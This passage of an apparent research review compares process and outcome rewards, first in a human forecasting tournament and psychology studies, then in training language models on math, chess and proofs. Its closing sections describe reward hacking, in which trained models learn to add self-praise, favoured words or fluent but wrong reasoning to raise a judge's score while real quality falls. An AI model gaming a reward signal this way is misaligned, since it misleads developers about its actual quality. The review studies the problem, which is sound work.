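A weaker form of the third premise could still be true if a process reward is better than no reward at all. A group with no accountability scored 0.411, much worse than the process group's 0.330. At face value, the process reward produced about 60% of the improvement that the outcome reward did. However, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign people to the no-accountability group at random. Its members joined through media coverage, used a separate platform and received neither training nor feedback. An outcome group on that platform scored 0.282, close to the main outcome group, so the two pools of recruits are less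 likely to have differed greatly. But the feedback alone could have caused much of the improvement.

The missing training probably matters less, because outcome forecasters who skipped the course did as well as those who took it. The guidelines taught in the course had improved accuracy in earlier seasons, but if teaching them made no difference to the averaged forecasts this time, rewarding people for applying them may have had little chance of improving accuracy either.

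### More persuasive explanations

Rewarding reasoning did change what people wrote. Raters scored comments from forecasters rewarded for reasoning 0.17 points higher than comments from those rewarded for results. Comments from the hybrid group, rewarded for both, scored 0.14 points higher than the results group's. The *Appendix* attributes most of this advantage to forecasters writing longer comments and ticking more guidelines. Adjusting for both cut the reasoning group's advantage to 0.01 points. The raters could not see the ticks, so they were responding to length and perhaps to how the guidelines shaped the argument.

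Chang and colleagues also measured whether the comments helped their readers. In one illustration, a forecaster gave a 15% chance to an official no-fly zone over part of Syria, and explained that the zone would take hundreds of American aircraft, cost about $1 billion a month and lack a clear legal basis. A reader who had forecast 30% rated the comment 4 out of 5 and lowered their forecast to 15%. The event did not happen, so the change improved the reader's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.045.

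After viewing a process comment, readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for hybrid comments and 8.2% for outcome comments. Across all groups, 85% of the changes improved accuracy. If that share applies to each group, every 1,000 views of process comments led to about 90 helpful changes and 16 harmful ones, compared with 70 and 12 for outcome comments.

This was a real benefit of the process reward, but it came from persuading more people. When a comment changed a reader's forecast, the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written it. If most changes had made forecasts worse, equally persuasive comments would have spread more errors.

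### Weak points of the experiment

The process group had slower and vaguer feedback. Outcome forecasters received accuracy scores whenever a question resolved, about three times a month. Process forecasters received their scores once a month. For the first three months, those scores left out peer ratings, and forecasters received examples of good comments instead. The exact formula was secret, so forecasters with low scores could not easily tell what to change. Chang and colleagues accept that more precise feedback might have raised the process group's accuracy.

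Another possible problem is in a sample letter to process forecasters in the *Appendix*. The letter first says that the researchers will judge them on the accuracy of their forecasts, and only then describes the process score. This may be an error only in the printed copy, but if forecasters received that wording, it would have blurred the difference between the groups.

A larger share of the process group also dropped out. Among people working alone, 78% of process forecasters stayed, compared with 86% of outcome forecasters. If the least committed people left, the process group would look better than it should, but the dropouts could also have made it look worse.

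The researchers tried only one version of each reward. Their process score was better supported than most, since its activity measures had predicted accuracy for three years, but different guidelines might have done better. The result is strong evidence against this process score on these questions, but weaker evidence against process rewards in general.

### Why earlier experiments favored process

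Psychologists had mostly reached the opposite conclusion. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews laboratory studies in which process accountability made people more attentive, more thorough and better calibrated. In one of the best known, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that it made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project. The usual explanation was that pressure for results makes people anxious without giving them guidance on how to succeed.

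Some of this evidence has weakened. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's study, and it failed even though the researchers strengthened the accountability instructions. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) found in two experiments that neither kind of accountability affected loss aversion. In Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), which is often cited in favor of process accountability, such accountability improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination in the other, but did not improve overall accuracy in either.

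*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants learned to judge how toxic pictured bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Some had to justify 20 of their 250 training judgments well enough for another person to reproduce them. This made them slightly less confident just after each justification, but it did not change their accuracy or their strategy. People who gave better justifications did not make more accurate judgments either.

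Hoffmann and colleagues compared justification with no accountability, whereas most earlier studies had compared process accountability with outcome accountability. They suggest that in those earlier studies, outcome accountability made people perform worse and process accountability did not make them perform better. But they paid all their participants for accuracy, so even the comparison group had a reason to focus on results.

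Patil and colleagues identify two further problems with the laboratory work. Participants judged on their reasoning usually expected to discuss their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while those judged on results often just received a bonus for accuracy. The first group also rarely knew what the evaluator considered good reasoning. People who know the standard can conform to it, but those who don't tend to consider several sides of a question because they may have to defend themselves against any objection.

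Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability helps, harms or makes no difference. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that it helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Moser, Wolff and Kraft (2013), in *The de-escalation of commitment*, found that people were less likely to persist with a failing course of action when told before deciding that they would be accountable to an unknown audience. When people know their audience, they may say what it wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals, found that accountability could lead managers to stress information their colleagues would accept over the most accurate information.

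### When a prescribed method helps

The kind of task also matters. In three experiments, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, compared the two kinds of accountability on simple and configural tasks. de Langhe's thesis, *Contingencies*, describes the first experiment in detail. Students made 120 predictions of how popular various mobile phones would be, and saw the right answer after each one. Each phone had three features, $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$, that could be 0 or 1. For some students, apart from random noise, popularity was a weighted sum:

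$$E = 1 + 3C_1 + 2C_2 + C_3$$

For the others, it was

$$7 - \tfrac{2}{3}(E - 4)^2$$

Under the first formula, a phone with all three features scores 7 and a phone with none scores 1. Under the second, both score 1, while a phone with only the first feature scores 7. A student has to learn which combinations succeed, because no feature is good or bad in itself.

Process accountability led to more accurate predictions than outcome accountability on the weighted sum, but made no difference on the configural task. De Langhe and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their method look harder for a rule about each feature. Such rules work for a weighted sum, but the configural task calls for remembering similar phones, which an expected interview does not improve. (The 2014 review by Patil and colleagues reports that outcome accountability did better on the configural task, but de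 Langhe and colleagues found no such advantage.)

Outcome accountability can also make people less accurate. The thesis describes an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) in which people judged from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honors. The experimenters gave them a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. People rewarded for accuracy abandoned the rule more often than the others and did worse. Someone who went against the rule in a random 30% of cases would be right only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the time.

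Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that in the same kind of task, process accountability made people stick too closely to the rules and outcome accountability made them stray too far. Which kind of accountability worked better depended partly on how good the prescribed rule was and how much of the outcome was unpredictable.

This helps explain why the tournament and laboratory results differed. In the honors task, the rule was hard to beat, and each result gave only noisy evidence about how to improve on it. In the tournament, the guidelines were useful but incomplete, and more than 130 questions with clear answers gave forecasters a chance to learn what the guidelines had missed. With only a few questions, or much more randomness, following the guidelines might have worked better. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability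 (2017)*, a dissertation by Welton Chang, the tournament study's lead author, reports that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no clear overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations on complex tasks, and process accountability by 0.96 on simple ones. But only three experiments counted as simple, and results varied widely within both categories. Complexity is a rough guide at best, since Sharon and colleagues rated the phone task as complex even though process accountability improved predictions in its additive version. It is more useful to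 ask whether anyone can state a method that reliably gives right answers, and whether people can learn a better one from results.

### From forecasters to language models

Some of what happened in the tournament could also happen in training. A developer who rewards reasoning usually chooses criteria that have correlated with good answers in the past, as Chang and colleagues did. If the criteria leave out something that matters, the reward won't teach it to the model. A model can also learn to write explanations that persuade more readers but are no more informative.

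Keeping the scoring formula secret would offer less protection with a model. Forecasters received about ten process scores in a season, whereas a model can receive millions during training. It can learn by trial and error what raises the score, even without being given the criteria, which is one way reward hacking begins.

The psychological case for process accountability is harder to apply to AI models, because training adjusts a model's parameters directly. It doesn't depend on making the model feel respected or reassuring it that bad luck won't count against it.

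Some ways of gaming an outcome reward require choices that a model in training may not have. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who earned bonuses for rising profits and met their targets by shifting the timing of shipments and payments. They warn that intelligence managers could raise their accuracy scores by taking on more easy predictions. A model that must answer the questions it is given can't do that, though it may find weaknesses in the program that checks its answers.

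Two other differences between models and these forecasters could have opposite effects on accuracy. A model can receive a process reward after every response, or even every step, so it need not face the slow feedback that may have held back the forecasters scored on process. But those forecasters knew how each question had turned out, and many probably wanted to be right whatever their score. A model trained only on a process reward isn't corrected by results, so it could drift further from accuracy than they did.

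The tournament is therefore more relevant to training AI systems on forecasts or policy advice, where nobody can write down a complete method, than to training them on mathematics, where the rules for a valid step are known in advance.

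## Does training on step quality beat training on final answers?

The forecasting tournament tested a process reward on people. Researchers can run a cleaner experiment on language models by training two copies of the same model, one rewarded for right answers and the other for good steps, and comparing them. Most of these experiments use math problems, which have answer keys and steps that a person or a program can check.

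### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of training in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers and, with the help of human checkers, correct answers whose solutions had at least one wrong step (trace errors). One such solution reached the correct answer, that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but included the earlier step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

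One copy of the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, so its training covered every step. Another copy wrote its own solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer. The two gave wrong answers about equally often (22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for learning from answers), but trace errors were much rarer with imitation (11.4% against 19.8%). Learning from answers took far less human labor, since it needed only the final number for each problem.

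The third premise is about rewarding good steps, which is different from imitating good solutions. In the same study, Uesato and colleagues came closer to testing that premise. They took the copy trained on human solutions and trained it further in three ways. One version learned from its own solutions that had right answers. Another learned from the solutions scored highest by an outcome reward model, which was trained to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The last version used a PRM trained on human labels that marked the first major mistake in a solution. At each step, the model proposed 96 continuations and kept the one the PRM scored highest.

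| Further training based on | Wrong final answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In every row, a reward model also helped choose among 96 finished solutions at test time. The PRM version beat the one trained on right answers by only 1.3 points, or about 17 of the 1,319 test problems, and did no better than the version trained with the outcome reward model. The trace error rates are too uncertain to rank the versions, because the PRM version's 3.8% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake.

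The two reward models may have had similar effects because both had learned to recognize correct steps. The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human labels for steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

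Lightman and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for process supervision the next year, though only in choosing among finished solutions. Their fixed solver wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the one the PRM ranked highest was right 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's choice among 100 solutions was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

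Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Step labels again worked better than labels for whole solutions. Whole-solution labels worked better when they came from the large PRM, which could reject a right answer reached through wrong steps, than when they came from an answer key. Some of the benefit of step labels therefore seems to come from not rewarding solutions that are right by luck.

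*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage on tasks that require several tools in sequence, such as a search engine followed by a calculator. PRMs beat outcome reward models at picking the best attempt by 19% when an untuned model wrote the attempts and by 11% when a fine-tuned model did. This supports the second premise but doesn't test the third, because the PRMs were again used to select among attempts.

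### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the R1 project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, lists the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step reward also risked reward hacking and would have needed regular retraining.

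Long reasoning traces can be hard to score step by step. A model may write "wait, let me try another way" and abandon half a page of work. That sentence is neither correct nor incorrect, and the abandoned work does no harm if the second attempt succeeds. Lightman and colleagues' scoring method, which multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct, would still lower the whole trace's score because of the false start.

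*DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason for not grading the steps, the hypothesis that human ways of reasoning may limit what a model discovers for itself. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for questions without checkable answers, but the one for helpfulness graded only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds, because longer use risked reward hacking.

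R1 became very good at mathematics without step rewards, but its results don't show how it would have done with good ones.

### How step rewards can speed up learning

An outcome reward penalizes every step of a failed solution, including the sound ones, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserve credit or blame. This is called the credit assignment problem. Sound steps also appear in successful solutions, so they are eventually rewarded more than they are penalized, but this takes many attempts, whereas a step reward can single out the faulty step immediately.

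The problem is worst when right answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time and makes five attempts. The chance that all five fail is $0.95^5$, or 77%. When that happens, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A step reward could still be higher for an attempt that went wrong near the end than for one that went wrong immediately. If the model solves the problem half the time, the five attempts include both successes and failures in 94% of cases, and it can learn from the outcome reward alone.

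### Adding rewards without changing the best solution

Extra rewards can change what a model learns to aim for. A solver that earns a bonus for every plausible step may do better by writing plausible steps than by finding the answer. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is a way to add step rewards without this risk. The developer gives each point in a solution a potential $\Phi$, a number for how promising the work looks so far. The added reward for a step is the change in potential:

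$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the work before the step and $s_{t+1}$ the work after it. (The general formula also allows later rewards to count for less.) The potential at the end of every solution is set to zero. Over a whole solution the intermediate potentials cancel, so the added rewards always sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, the negative of the starting potential. That sum is the same for every solution to the problem.

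Suppose the potentials come from a judge who is easily impressed by style. A plain three-step solution gets the right answer, and a polished one gets a wrong answer.

| | Plain and right | Polished and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Potential at the start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Potential after step 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Potential after step 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Potential at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Added rewards for the three steps | −0.1, +0.2, −0.3 | +0.4, +0.3, −0.9 |
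| Sum of added rewards | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Reward for the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The right solution leads by 1, as it would with no added rewards. If the developer instead added the judge's scores after steps 1 and 2 to the reward, the right solution would get 0.1 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.4 and the wrong one 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, so training would favor the wrong solution.

Shaping doesn't change which solution is best, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning either. This judge's potentials would probably slow learning, since the right solution begins with a penalty and the wrong one with a bonus. Shaping also has no effect in a training loop like DeepSeek's, which gives every word of a response the same advantage. The added rewards would sum to −0.2 for every response in the group, so they would cancel when the loop subtracts the average. They matter only if the loop credits each step separately.

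In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues propose a progress reward, which is the change in the chance of a right answer as estimated with a second model. It works in a similar way and also leaves the best solution unchanged. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the best solution stays the same whichever second model supplies the estimates, as long as the estimates are accurate for that model. A poor second model may still make training less effective.

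Jia and colleagues also proved that rewarding the expected result after each step, rather than the change in that result, can fail. For example, in an invented exam question with three steps, a safe method always earns 0.6 of the marks. A better method can earn full marks, but the second model usually gets it wrong.

| | Expected mark after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of expected marks | Sum of changes from a start of 0.3 |
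|---|---|---|---|
| Safe method | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Better method | 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Rewarding the expected mark at each step favors the safe method, which receives 0.6 three times, while rewarding the change in expected mark between steps favors the better method. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the strategy that maximizes the faulty reward scores below the true best strategy by at least a third of the maximum score.

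### Whether outcome feedback needs more data

Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes doesn't take far more data than learning from steps, apart from a factor that depends on the length of the solutions. Researchers have often assumed that it does. The proof considers a fixed collection of solutions written by one model. One learner receives the true reward for every step, and another receives only the total for each solution. The second learner can find the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals, then treat them as the real ones. If solutions containing a certain step have totals 0.3 higher than otherwise similar solutions, the fitted reward for that step will be about 0.3 higher than for the step it replaces.

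For a new model $\pi$, the fitted rewards predict its average total reward with an error of at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

- $H$ is the number of steps in a solution.
- $n$ is the number of solutions in the collection.
- $C$ measures how well the collection covers what the new model does. If the new model takes some step in 20% of its solutions and the old one took it in 2%, $C$ is at least 10.
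- $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails.

The term $C$ is surprising because the second learner needs only examples of the individual steps, not of whole solutions like the new model's. The drawback is that, with the other quantities fixed, the data needed for a given error grows with the cube of $H$, so doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many solutions.

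The theorem assumes that the true step rewards are among those the learner considers, and that the data come from a fixed collection, whereas training loops like DeepSeek's keep producing new solutions. It also assumes that each situation captures everything relevant about how the solver got there. A chess position does this fairly well, and many sequences of moves can lead to the same position. For a language model that writes word by word, the situation is the entire text so far, which only one sequence of words can produce. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge when discussing a related training method, covering the steps then means covering whole solutions. If a new model is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 steps in a solution, it is about 13,800 times as likely to write the whole solution, and $C$ can be that large. Poor coverage hurts step feedback too, so outcome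 feedback may still be no worse, but the bound no longer guarantees that a realistic amount of data is enough.

In the theorem, both learners also receive the same reward, but one sees it in more detail. If only the final answer is rewarded, the true reward for every earlier step is zero, so the detailed data contain no extra information. Lightman and colleagues' labelers supplied a different kind of information by marking where a solution first went wrong. The theorem weakens the argument that outcome feedback is inherently too sparse to learn from, but it doesn't show how much such labels would help.

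### Step rewards that a program can check

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports a large advantage for process rewards. The researchers trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on GSM8K under five mixtures of process and outcome reward. Before training, the model answered 33.1% of the test problems correctly without writing out any reasoning.

| Weight on process | Weight on outcome | Right answers after training |
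|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the worked solution supplied with the problem, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the worked one. It did not measure how expert the reasoning looked. It also used more information than the outcome reward, which needed only the final answer. The last calculation in a worked solution normally gives the answer, so the process reward partly rewarded right answers too.

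Requiring steps to match a worked solution is also stricter than requiring them to be correct. Suppose the worked solution to the flour problem is 300 ÷ 4 = 75 and 75 × 6 = 450. A model that writes 300 × 6 = 1,800 and 1,800 ÷ 4 = 450 makes no mistake, but it would earn only half the reward because only one of its two steps matches.

This training did not clearly improve the model's reasoning. On 45 test problems, 22% of the process-trained model's traces were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 60% for the model trained on a mixture with 90% process reward. The abstract describes the process-trained model's steps as more valid, which is at odds with these figures. The process-trained model's traces were also much longer than the worked solutions and often contradicted themselves. Rewarding each step separately seems to have encouraged correct calculations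 but not a coherent argument connecting them.

Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once and call the ten-point gap indicative. Accuracy fell from 53.8% to 49.3% when process reward replaced 10% of the outcome reward, then rose again at larger shares of process reward. They suspect that the two rewards conflicted, but the dip could also mean that results vary by several points from run to run.

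Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, used chess, where a strong program can check much of what a model writes about a position. They first trained two eight-billion-parameter models to imitate 10,000 artificial analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis listed candidate moves, what they captured, the likely continuation and the estimated chance of winning. They then trained two versions of each model with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. One version was rewarded for the quality of its chosen move and for using the right format. The other was also rewarded for making true claims and for choosing the move that its own analysis rated highest, with more weight on the kinds of claim it still got wrong most often. The results for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, were as follows.

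| | After imitation only | Rewarded for moves | Rewarded for moves and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Chose the move its own analysis rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Described captures correctly | 39.9% | 21.5% | 61.5% |

The step rewards made the reasoning far more accurate but left the choice of moves almost unchanged. Estimated playing strength was slightly higher with step rewards, at 1706 versus 1670 on the chess rating scale, so they may have had a small benefit that the share of best moves doesn't capture. The other model showed the same pattern more strongly. Its agreement with its own analysis fell from 98% to 31% when training rewarded only moves, but was 99% when training also rewarded claims.

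The models were already consistent after imitation, so step rewards mostly kept that consistency from falling. Consistency was also one of the things rewarded. The improvement in describing captures is more impressive because it went well beyond the starting level.

Kim and colleagues found much the same on GSM8K with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. They compared two versions, both first trained by imitation. The version trained with outcome rewards alone got 76.0% of the answers right, and the version trained with step rewards as well got 76.3%. With step rewards, the share of correct arithmetic steps rose from 66% to 91%, and the share of final answers that matched the conclusion of the trace rose from 62% to 89%. The better arithmetic brought surprisingly few extra right answers, perhaps because the model's answers didn't depend heavily on the steps it wrote.

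This result contrasts with the ten-point gain that Palandye and colleagues found on the same problem set with a model of similar size. Their outcome-trained model reached only 53.8%, which left more room for step rewards to help. The experiments also differed in the model, the preparation and the reward. Kim and colleagues added step rewards to the outcome reward, while Palandye and colleagues' best version used step rewards alone.

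### Step scores from a learned judge

Few subjects have anything like a chess program or a set of worked solutions to check steps against, so developers often have to rely on a learned judge. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a process reward model (PRM) trained without an answer key, on labels produced by extensive automatic checking. A solver trained with this PRM's scores averaged 41.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 38.0% for a solver trained on the true answers. The PRM-trained solver also scored higher on all six tests in the study. The PRM worked best when it wrote out its reasons before judging each step. Solvers did worse when trained with a version that gave no reasons or with one that judged only the final outcome.

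This is the most encouraging result for developers who have no answer key, because training on learned step scores beat training on real answers. But the margin was only about three points, and two of the three tests were editions of AIME, which has 30 problems a year. The subject was still mathematics, where more checking can find a definite mistake.

In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) still checked final answers against an answer key, but added a bonus based on scores from a process reward model (PRM). The PRM estimated the chance of success after each step, and the bonus was the average of these estimates, minus a penalty where they fluctuated. A fluent wrong solution could still score well. In one example, a solution scored 0.736 despite giving the wrong maximum for an expression in four variables.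 It assumed that all four were equal and derived 0.75 through tidy, plausible steps, but the true maximum is about 0.81.

The remedy, called centering, subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in a group from each wrong solution's score. The average here was 0.643, so the bonus for this solution shrank to 0.093. Right solutions keep their full scores. The bonuses for wrong solutions now average zero, but higher-scoring wrong solutions still get more than lower-scoring ones, so the solver can learn something even when every attempt fails.

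The table gives the percentage of right answers for a model with 1.5 billion parameters that made eight attempts per problem during training.

| Test | Outcome reward only | With step scores, not centered | With step scores, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 74.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.3 | 30.8 | 35.1 |
| MinervaMath | 14.6 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 48.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 10.7 |

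Centered step scores helped on four of these five tests. Uncentered scores gave mixed results, with no benefit on MATH-500 or OlympiadBench. Doubling the number of attempts with outcome rewards alone raised the MATH-500 score only to 69.7%, so centered scores helped more than extra attempts did. But the comparison doesn't fully count the compute used to run the PRM. With a seven-billion-parameter solver, centered scores again did best on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%), but on AMC 2023 they did worse than an outcome-only version (57% against 66%).

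Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centering reduces noise without changing the average direction of training. That can't be quite right, because removing a bonus from wrong solutions makes those solutions less likely. Centering also widens the gap between right and wrong solutions, since only the right ones keep their full scores. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger reward for right answers rather than from information about the steps.

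Kim and colleagues also used a general model judge to provide step rewards in chess. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded each analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and the solver earned rewards for these grades as well as for its moves. Two other models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, then rated the resulting analyses from 1 to 5 on the same qualities.

| Training reward | Rating by GPT-4o | Rating by Gemini 3 Flash |
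|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Moves and the judge's grades | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Moves and verified claims | 3.42 | 3.50 |

The solver that trained on a judge's grades got lower ratings than the one that trained on moves alone. It often rambled, as if thinking aloud, and Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini treated the rambling as careful reasoning. The verified version had an advantage because its fixed format always included concrete moves and win rates, which the clarity rating favored. These ratings measure the writing, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two process rewards led to better moves.

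It is harder to train a model to write proofs without a judge, because a proof has no short answer to compare with a key. Shao and colleagues rewarded their model for how highly a judge rated its proofs, and for finding and fixing flaws in its own work before submitting it. They alternated between improving the judge and improving the writer. As proofs became harder to grade, they spent more computation on checking them and used the results to train the judge further, without new human labels. The model performed strongly on competition mathematics. But a proof is correct only if its reasoning is sound, so rewarding good reasoning in a proof also rewards the right result, which is not true of a forecast.

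### What the successful rewards had in common

Of the four senses of a good process, correctness accounts for most of the positive results.

| Study | What the process signal measured | Sense of "good" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, imitation | Likeness to human solutions | Follows expert practice | Similar answers, fewer reasoning errors |
| Uesato and colleagues, PRM | No major mistake so far | Correct | Answers slightly better than with answer checks alone |
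| Lightman and colleagues | Correct and reasonable steps | Mostly correct | Better choice among finished solutions |
| Palandye and colleagues | Calculations that match a worked solution | Correct and follows expert practice | 10 points more right answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Claims that a program confirmed | Correct | Similar answers, far better reasoning |
| *ScalePRM* | A PRM's verdicts on the steps | Correct | 3 points more right answers |
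| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | Estimated chance of success after each step | Raises the chance of a right answer | 6.5 points more on MATH-500 |
| Shao and colleagues | Completeness and rigor of a proof | Correct | Strong proofs |

None of these methods rewarded reasoning just for looking expert. Training on GPT-4o-mini's grades came closest, and it produced analyses that other judges rated less favorably. Most of the successful rewards also relied on something more reliable than a reader's impression, such as an answer key, a worked solution, a chess program or human labelers who had a reference solution. A rubric that rewards a political forecast for citing past cases and weighing alternatives has no such check, so the gains in mathematics are weak evidence that it would make forecasts more accurate.

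## What happens when a model is trained to maximize a reasoning score

A reasoning score can predict which of a model's existing responses are accurate, but stop predicting accuracy once the model is trained to maximize the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that early in training, high scores usually reflect real quality. Later, training pushes the model toward responses unlike those the scorer learned from, and the score can then depend mostly on superficial features.

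Overoptimization occurs when a score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 demonstration by Gao and colleagues that, past a certain point, training a model to score well with a learned reward model lowered its score from a more trusted reward model. According to *Reward Under Attack*, larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

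### Selecting errors and learning to make them

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of soundness and style, and that before training the two vary independently across responses, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The score then correlates .71 with soundness, far above the validity of any score for single forecasts in the tournament.

A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of ten responses gets one that scores about 2.2 points above average. Half of that gain is better soundness and the rest is style, because selecting for a high score also selects for any scoring error that raised it.

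Selection can do worse if the judge has a rare but large weakness. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that adds 10 points to this judge's score. The best of ten responses will almost never contain it. Among 10,000 responses, about ten will, and the winner will be the best of those ten. Its soundness will be about 1.1 points above average, the same as when choosing from only ten responses. Without the phrase, it would have been about 2.7 points above average.

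Training adds a different problem, because it changes which responses the model writes. Suppose a given amount of training can either raise soundness by 1 point, or raise style by 5 points but lower soundness by 1 because the extra style displaces some of the working. Improving style raises the score by 4 points and improving soundness raises it by only 1, so the reward favors the change that makes the reasoning worse, which we couldn't have predicted from the correlation of .71.

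Style is often easier to improve than soundness. A model can include a checking step in any response, but it can't always find the mistake that a real check would reveal. If every response soon reaches the maximum score for style, the problem is limited because the remaining differences in score come from soundness.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built almost exactly this kind of score in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge graded a response's quality. Another checked for a single feature: certain words, a blessing, a fixed format or praise for the response itself. The reward was the quality grade plus 0.5 if the feature was present. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks, using one feature at a time. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature, and the reward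 kept climbing while the quality grade stalled or fell. In the other two, it never learned to produce the feature, probably because it hardly ever did so by chance.

The damage also appeared on separate tests. On a set of health questions, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained on the quality grade alone scored 47.4, and one trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 36.1.

The model learned to exploit some features much sooner than others. In training on instruction-following, it began to exploit the favored words after about 116 rounds and self-praise after about 478. The features it exploited early were those that had correlated with good responses at the start of training, when the reward for quality also reinforced them. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it is a problem for developers who choose criteria because they correlate with good answers, since a model may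 learn to fake those criteria first.

### Training on step scores alone

*Reward Under Attack*, from March 2026, tested how well two families of process reward models (PRMs) work as training targets. Skywork's PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of success after each step, and the last estimate serves as the solution's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to identify wrong steps, so the researchers used its lowest step score as the solution's score.

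Before any training, the researchers altered solutions and measured how the scores changed. The table gives the average change for the two larger PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

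When the researchers added a false assumption, the Qwen PRM lowered its score sharply for some solutions and hardly changed it for others. The study's discussion describes Skywork as better at catching mismatched questions, but the averages suggest it is slightly worse.

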